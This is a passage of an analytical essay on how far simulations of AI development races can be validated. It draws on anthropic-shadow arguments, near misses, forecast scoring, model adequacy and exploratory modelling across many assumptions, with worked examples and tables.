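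Some disasters are missing from the records because somebody hid them. The Soviet government didn't acknowledge the R-16 missile explosion until 1989, so anyone relying on official accounts before then would have missed it. A more puzzling selection effect arises if a catastrophe would have killed everyone who could have studied it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history look too safe. They consider a supervolcanic eruption that has a probability *P* of occurring in some period, with a probability *Q* that humanity survives it. In their example, *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1. Imagine 1,000 Earths. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and on the other 500 there is one, which humanity survives on only 50. So there are 550 Earths with people left, and on 50 of these (9%) people find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times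 as high. In general, the true chance exceeds the observed one by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

If everyone is sure to survive, the factor is 1 and there is no bias. As survival becomes less likely, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history justifies no confidence in estimates of the risk of events that would certainly wipe out humanity. On this view, if a catastrophe in any of our eight races would have killed everyone, the clean record would be useless, because anyone alive to read it would find eight races without a catastrophe whether the risk was 5% or 30%.

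Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on what other evidence they could have had. He compares the argument to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only large fish normally reveals nothing about small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. Humanity's survival is likewise evidence that deadly events are rare.

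In the volcano example, suppose people look back on 11 periods and find one eruption, a frequency of 9%. Given that they survived, this frequency is 3.9 times more probable if the true chance is 50% than if it is 9%, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 11 periods is 281 times more probable if the chance is 9% than if it is 50%. The combined evidence therefore favours 9% by a factor of 72 (281 divided by 3.9), the same as if survival had been certain.

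Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so nobody would object if she treated its survival as evidence. A human who knows the same history differs from her only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect an estimate of volcanic risk. By the same reasoning, the Bayes factor for our eight races stays at 11.5 even if a catastrophe would have killed everyone.

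He assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. He expects this to be controversial, since some theories treat a person's own existence as evidence about how many people there are. Still, his reply identifies a real gap in the original argument, which takes survival as given before any inference from the record.

For most past races, the dispute makes little difference. The next table shows the Bayes factor for the 5% model if researchers take their own survival for granted, as Ćirković and colleagues do:

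| Chance that people survive a catastrophe to record it | Bayes factor from eight clean races |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 0% | 1.0 |

Plane crashes, reactor accidents and launch-pad explosions leave plenty of people to investigate them, so they belong in the top row. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed a vast number of people but probably left some who could record it. The disagreement matters much only for catastrophes that kill nearly everyone.

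### What near misses add

People survive near misses, so near misses can be used as evidence even when the catastrophe itself would have left no witnesses. They can also reverse the conclusion from a clean record. Suppose again that four of the eight races had a near miss and the others had no serious incident. This record favours the 30% model over the 5% model with careful competitors by a factor of 51, but it favours the 5% model with good containment over the 30% model by a factor of 12.

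A list of near misses is therefore not enough to show that a race was dangerous. The researcher also needs to know how likely each incident was to become a catastrophe, and four survived incidents are little evidence of that. Carter and Woolson's formula still allows a chance as high as 53% per incident. Ćirković and colleagues' model can provide an estimate instead of a bound. If the researcher initially treats every chance from 0% to 100% as equally likely, surviving four incidents lowers the estimated chance that the next one is fatal from 50% to 17%.

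Even when the details of an incident are known, people may disagree about what it shows. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. His judgement may have prevented a nuclear war, or the system may have had enough checks to prevent one without him, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. To decide which is right, a researcher would have to find out what the superiors would probably have done and how other officers handled false alarms.

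Near misses are also easy to count selectively. Historians have searched the Cuban missile crisis for them far more thoroughly than most other crises, so a higher count there may partly reflect the more thorough search. A fair comparison needs a definition of a near miss fixed in advance, such as any false warning that reached a head of government, and an equally thorough search of every case.

### What a mismatch shows

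If a ninth race ended in catastrophe, the nine races together would still favour the 5% model by a factor of 1.9, even though a catastrophe is six times as probable under the 30% model. If a tenth race also ended in catastrophe, the record would favour the 30% model by a factor of about 3.

On the day of the 2016 American presidential election, for example, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning and the Princeton Election Consortium gave her 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Crane and Martin, 2017). Donald Trump's victory was 28 times more probable under the first forecast than under the second. His victory is fairly strong evidence against the 99% forecast but hardly any against the 72% forecast, since events with a 28% chance happen often.

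Judging such forecasts by their results takes a long time. Grimmer and colleagues calculate that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone who tosses a coin. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives the winner an 89% chance would need 2,588 years to outperform one who says 85% just as reliably. AI races may be too rare, and change too much from one to the next, for anyone to collect such a record.

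There may also be a limit to how well anyone can predict the outcome of a single crisis. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that wars typically result from things that neither researchers nor the governments involved can observe beforehand. If he is right, even a very good simulation should often be uncertain whether a particular crisis will end in war, and one wrong prediction is weak evidence against it.

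People can defend a bad model indefinitely by saying that "unlikely things happen", so critics need other ways to judge it. Crane and Martin propose judging a forecast before the outcome by whether its data are relevant, whether the model allows for the main sources of variation, and whether the meaning of its probabilities is clear. They think the 2016 election models failed because they didn't properly allow for the ways polls could mislead. A simulation of an AI race could fail in the same way if its designers assumed that a company's published safety reports were complete.

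A single historical case can refute a simulation in which it could not happen. For example, if one developer held back a finished system, that would refute a simulation in which no developer ever does so, but not one that gave such a decision a 10% chance.

Simulations that predict more than the final outcome can be tested with fewer cases. If the 5% model with careful competitors is correct, researchers who counted only catastrophes would typically need about 12 races before the evidence favoured it over the 30% model by a factor of ten. If they also recorded near misses, four or five races would be enough.

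## Carrying a validated result over to a race without precedent

Testing a simulation against even four or five well-documented races would only show how it performs under their conditions. A race to build transformative AI would differ from all of them, so researchers would be using a model tested on one range of conditions to draw conclusions about another.

A validated result is hardest to carry over when the new race changes a condition that never varied in the past. Suppose every past crisis lasted ten days, with one major decision a day, and about a tenth of them ended in disaster. In one model, each decision has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. In a rival model, each day does. Both predict a 9.6% risk per crisis, and no amount of data from such crises could separate them. Now suppose AI advisers let governments make a hundred major decisions a day. The per-decision model then predicts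 a risk above 99.9%, while the per-day model still predicts 9.6%.

### Truth and adequacy

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can establish the truth of a model of a natural system, because natural systems are open, meaning that things outside the model can affect the outcome. The paper calls establishing a model's truth "verification", which is a much stronger requirement than checking that a program follows its own rules. For example, someone says she will stay at home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete, and you can't tell from the failed prediction what was missing.

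A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is correct. Someone who plans to stay home and work if it rains may be at home on a sunny day too, because she decided to work anyway. A model can also match the data for the wrong reason, or because two of its errors cancel out. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observations only makes a model more probable. They also cite a review of five studies that compared hydrological models with later events. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because it had changed in ways they didn't expect.

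Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, agrees that nobody can prove a model true, and notes that most models contain assumptions their designers know to be false. She thinks researchers should instead test whether a model is adequate for a purpose. A model is adequate if people who use it in a certain way and in certain circumstances are very likely to achieve that purpose. An accurate model can fail this test, for instance if it is meant to explain something but its equations are too complicated for its users to understand.

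One of Parker's examples is a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta up to 2100. Since the outcomes weren't yet known, its evaluators checked whether it correctly indicated when lakes had passed damaging levels in past years, and whether changes to the simulated dikes reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. Parker points out that they didn't explain why passing these checks was enough.

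Adequacy is a more reasonable standard than truth, but it doesn't remove the problem of new conditions. Rather than wait for a reactor accident to test a model of how radioactive material spreads, researchers test it on other materials in other places. If the ground there is simpler than the ground around the reactor, a good result only weakly supports using the model at the reactor.

The purpose can also be too modest. Oreskes and colleagues describe a proposal to judge nuclear waste models by whether they could adequately show compliance with regulations, which left open whether the regulations were adequate. Similarly, a simulation might be good enough to check that a developer follows its safety framework, even if the framework would not prevent a catastrophe.

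### What would have to stay the same

A result can carry over to a race that looks very different, as long as the conditions it depends on stay the same. Advanced AI could change at least five of those conditions.

**Actors.** People made the decisions in all the crises, arms races and technology competitions that researchers have compared with simulations. Jackson (2026) notes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI agents might augment or even replace human actors. Results that depend on human psychology, such as the tendency to copy a rival's Unsafe move in the race game, would then be less reliable. Wu and colleagues found limited variety in language models, so the actors might also become more alike. If rival governments took advice from similar models, they could all misread a crisis in the same way.

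**Incentives.** A team of structural biologists can work faster or more carefully, but it can do little to slow its rivals. In Root's model of the United States and China, sabotage is the equilibrium. A trailing state with that option might attack the leader's data centres instead of cutting its own safety tests, so evidence about how competition affects how carefully people work may not apply to that state.

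**Information.** Disk drive makers could buy a rival's latest product, and satellite photographs helped correct American estimates of Soviet missiles. An AI developer, however, can use its best system internally for months without releasing it. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal for new research, warns that when everyone keeps intelligence secret, a warning sign may appear only when it is time to react. Results from races in which competitors could see each other's progress would then be a poor guide to an AI race.

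The July crisis of 1914 lasted about five weeks and the Cuban missile crisis 13 days. If AI advisers cut the time for a decision to hours, replaying those crises would test a simulation on a kind of deliberation that no longer happened. AI that does AI research also increases how much research gets done in a month. With the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred at Anthropic, stopping all research for six weeks would lose as much progress as stopping for about ten weeks without AI's help. Results measured in calendar time, such as Richardson's yearly reaction coefficients, would need rescaling.

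**The size and permanence of the prize.** A report from RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which AI capabilities, their use in the economy and reinvestment reinforce each other until followers can no longer catch up. In the protein races, by contrast, the losers kept much of the credit and could compete again. Evidence from races like these probably understates how much competitors would rush if losing were permanent. But the claim that losing would be permanent also comes from a model, and if it is wrong, the evidence from past races will be more useful.

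Researchers can test the effects of some of these changes. Oreskes and colleagues note that a model has more support when it passes tests in varied settings, including ones unlike the setting of interest. In the race game, researchers could give some players an AI adviser and halve the decision time for others. They could also run several races in a row and let the winner of each start the next one ahead. If players still copied their rival's Unsafe moves in all these versions, researchers would have more reason to expect the same behavior in a new kind of race.

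### Five kinds of claim

Past evidence supports some kinds of claim about AI races much better than others. The table gives a published example of each kind, starting with the easiest to support.

| What the claim is about | Published example | What past evidence can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mechanism exists | Root: rivals may sabotage each other although cooperation would bring more growth | A single well-documented case can help |
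| Its direction | Fernández Domingos and Han: falling behind drives unsafe development | Controlled comparisons in varied settings |
| Its size | Lifland: delaying a training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days | Measurements under similar conditions |
| Its timing | Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down | Trends, as long as they continue |
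| The probability of catastrophe | Armstrong and colleagues' formulas: 67% for five teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, if each team knows its own capability | Very little |

In 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain destroyed equipment for making heavy water, which German scientists wanted for their nuclear research. One such case is enough to show that states sometimes sabotage a rival's work on a powerful technology, but not that two nuclear powers at peace would do so or would settle into sabotaging each other.

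The direction of an effect can stay the same even when its size changes, as it does if a larger prize only strengthens an existing pressure to rush. But the direction can also reverse, as in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model of laggards. Researchers haven't yet established the direction for the test claim about falling behind, even in the laboratory, because the regressions gave both positive and negative signs.

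A claim about the size of an effect is more fragile than a claim about its direction. Lifland's estimate of two or three days depends on how much research Anthropic continues during the delay and how much that research contributes to progress. A change in either could alter the estimate severalfold without reversing the direction of the effect.

Predicting when something will happen usually requires knowing the size of several effects and starting from an accurate estimate of current conditions. However, a forecast for the next few months can rely on a current trend and can soon be checked. It may therefore deserve more confidence than an estimate of a policy's effect, so the order in the table is only a rough guide.

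Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires estimating almost everything that contributes to it, so the uncertainties compound. Suppose a catastrophe needs four things to go wrong, and the evidence supports a chance of between 50% and 80% for each, given the ones before it. The overall probability could then be between 6% and 41%. Armstrong and colleagues' 67% follows from invented values for hostility and skill, so it is not a forecast.

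### Forecasts that never get a score

Policymakers often want conditional forecasts, such as how much safer a race would be if the United States and China agreed to a pause. If they never agree, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. Parker describes the same problem in climate science, where researchers project the climate under several greenhouse gas emissions scenarios, at most one of which will occur. A forecaster can therefore make bold claims about unlikely conditions with little risk of being proved wrong.

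Even if the condition occurs, researchers can score only part of the claim. Suppose a simulation gives a 10% chance of catastrophe with a pause and 20% without one. If the two governments pause and no catastrophe follows, researchers can score the 10%, but they can't observe the same race without the pause, so the claim that pausing halves the risk remains untested. Comparing several races wouldn't necessarily test it either, because governments are most likely to pause when a race already looks dangerous. Races with pauses might then end badly more often, even if pausing helped.

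Short-term predictions can test parts of the simulation before the race ends. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters can compare many predictions with outcomes, from "climate-like" tasks, where the outcome is known only long after the model is out of date. Predicting how an AI race ends is climate-like, but predicting some of the steps towards that end is closer to weather-like. For example, a simulation could predict every month whether each of five developers will do less testing than it had planned, producing 60 forecasts a year.

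Suppose the simulation gives each of these events an 80% chance, and 80% of them happen. About 56 independent forecasts would give researchers an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the simulation has a better Brier score than always predicting 50%. In practice it would take longer than a year because the outcomes aren't independent, since a company that cuts its testing in one month is more likely to do so in the next.

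Good short-term predictions don't guarantee good long-term ones. According to Thompson and Smith, today's weather models contain less information about the weather a year ahead than the historical record for that time of year. The intermediate predictions used to test a simulation should therefore involve the mechanism its long-term conclusion depends on. Predicting next month's benchmark scores, for example, hardly tests whether trailing developers neglect safety. A failed prediction can be more informative than a successful one, because if a simulation can't predict how developers will respond to a rival's new model next month, there is little reason to trust its account of how they will behave at the end of the race.

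### What to do with a model that nobody can validate

*Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) calls a model bad if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if there is no clear evidence for or against it. Hodges was writing mainly about combat models, but most AI-race simulations also meet this definition of bad. The table shows how Hodges would judge six legitimate uses of such a model, with a possible example of each from AI races.

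| Use | Test of success | Example for AI races |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | The summaries are correct, or people collect better data | A list of each developer's computing power |
| Running part of an automatic system | The whole system works | A rule that sends evaluators to the models that most need testing |
| Arguing from a favourable case | Reality differs from the model only in ways that strengthen the conclusion | Rejecting a treaty that fails even with perfect inspections |
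| Suggesting ideas | It produces many good ideas for its cost | Finding a crisis that nobody had planned for |
| Selling an idea | It illustrates the idea and its benefits, and the seller believes in them | A written scenario such as *AI 2027* |
| Training people | They learn the intended behaviour | RAND's *Infinite Potential* games |

If a treaty fails in a simulation that favours it, that can support a firm conclusion about the world. Suppose that in a simulation, inspectors find every large data centre, but states still gain by breaking the treaty. Real inspectors would miss some data centres, which would make cheating easier. If every other difference between the simulation and reality also favours cheating, the treaty would fail in reality too. The argument can't show that a treaty which succeeds in the simulation would work. It also becomes harder to make as a model grows more complicated,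 because there are more differences to check.

A model that suggests ideas provides no evidence that they are true. Hodges imagines replacing a combat model with a 15-year-old nephew who writes numbers on blank charts. Researchers would throw away any chart they couldn't explain and keep the rest, which would leave them in the same logical position as if the numbers had come from the model.

### Looking for policies that hold up

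Analysts can also run an uncertain model under many assumptions. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, recommend varying all the uncertain inputs together instead of one at a time. They would let analysts call a model "valid for exploratory analysis" even if it isn't reliable under all conditions. They also want experts to be able to explain the model's findings as a coherent story. Looking for such a story can expose mistakes, but the example of the nephew suggests that people can find one for almost any numbers.

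The early race model by Armstrong and colleagues is simple enough to explore by hand. In the version where each team knows only its own capability, suppose there are five teams and a government can either cut their number to two or halve the enmity between them. The table gives the probability of disaster. As before, a higher *µ* means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking.

| Starting enmity | *µ* | No policy | Two teams | Half the enmity |
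|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 92% | 83% | 86% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| 1 | 6 | 6.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 86% | 78% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 44% | 19% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row. Reducing the number of teams lowers it even more in three rows, but raises it in the last. A government that wants to be sure of not raising the risk should halve the enmity. One that wants to limit its regret, the difference between the risk under its chosen policy and under the best option in that row, should reduce the number of teams, because its regret would never exceed 3.2 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for halving the enmity.

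*Validation of exploratory modeling*, a RAND paper from 1994, argues that researchers doing this kind of work should validate their research strategy instead of the model, by justifying which models they include, how they choose cases from them, and how they draw conclusions from the results. The example above is weak on all three. It uses one model and six convenient settings, and its conclusion depends on how "holding up" is defined. Adding a model in which the weaker team can win by luck would be a start. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) also recommends using several models.

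Some recent AI policy proposals follow the same reasoning. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that developers' safety policies control decisions within one company but adapt poorly to shocks outside it. It recommends asking which actions would work across many futures. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

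*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes testing policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. The proposal also warns that if several think tanks adapted the same basic model, they could all overlook the same problem.

### Model results, the world and unstated intuition

Running a simulation ten thousand times makes it easy to mistake its results for facts about the world. Thompson and Smith describe people who make this mistake as being in "model-land". If 30% of simulated races end in catastrophe, anyone who reports a 30% real-world risk is assuming that the model's structure is perfect.

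In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that global temperature in 2100 had only about a two-thirds chance of falling within the range that contained the central 90% of its climate model results. Someone using the race simulation could make a similar correction. Suppose the simulation gives a 30% risk of catastrophe, but they think there is a 25% chance that its structure is badly wrong. If they have no idea how likely a catastrophe would be in that case, they can say only that the overall risk lies between 22.5% and 47.5%.

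No number of runs can reveal something the model leaves out. Thompson and Smith give the example of economic models without a financial sector, in which a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 may have been impossible. Similarly, no start-up could take the lead in Intelligence Rising.

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) defends explicit models against critics who ask whether anyone can validate them. People who imagine how a war or an epidemic would unfold are already using a model, but they haven't written it down, so nobody can check whether its assumptions are consistent or see what would happen if one of them changed. For example, an official might be convinced that trailing developers neglect safety without noticing that this depends on second place being worthless. If the official had to enter a value for second place in an explicit model, the assumption would at least be visible.

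This is a good reason to build simulations, but it shows only that explicit models are easier to criticise and correct, not that they are more accurate. In Green's study of eight conflicts, game theorists did no better than students using unaided judgement. Thompson and Smith reject the idea that a misleading model is worth using because it is the best available. When a forecast contains almost no information, they would base the decision on other considerations.

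Officials could make their intuitions easier to test by writing down their assumptions and short-term forecasts before they see a simulation's results. Researchers could then score the officials' forecasts and the simulation's on the same events. If the simulation did no better after a year or two, officials would have little reason to prefer its numbers to their own, though they might still use it to find gaps in their plans.
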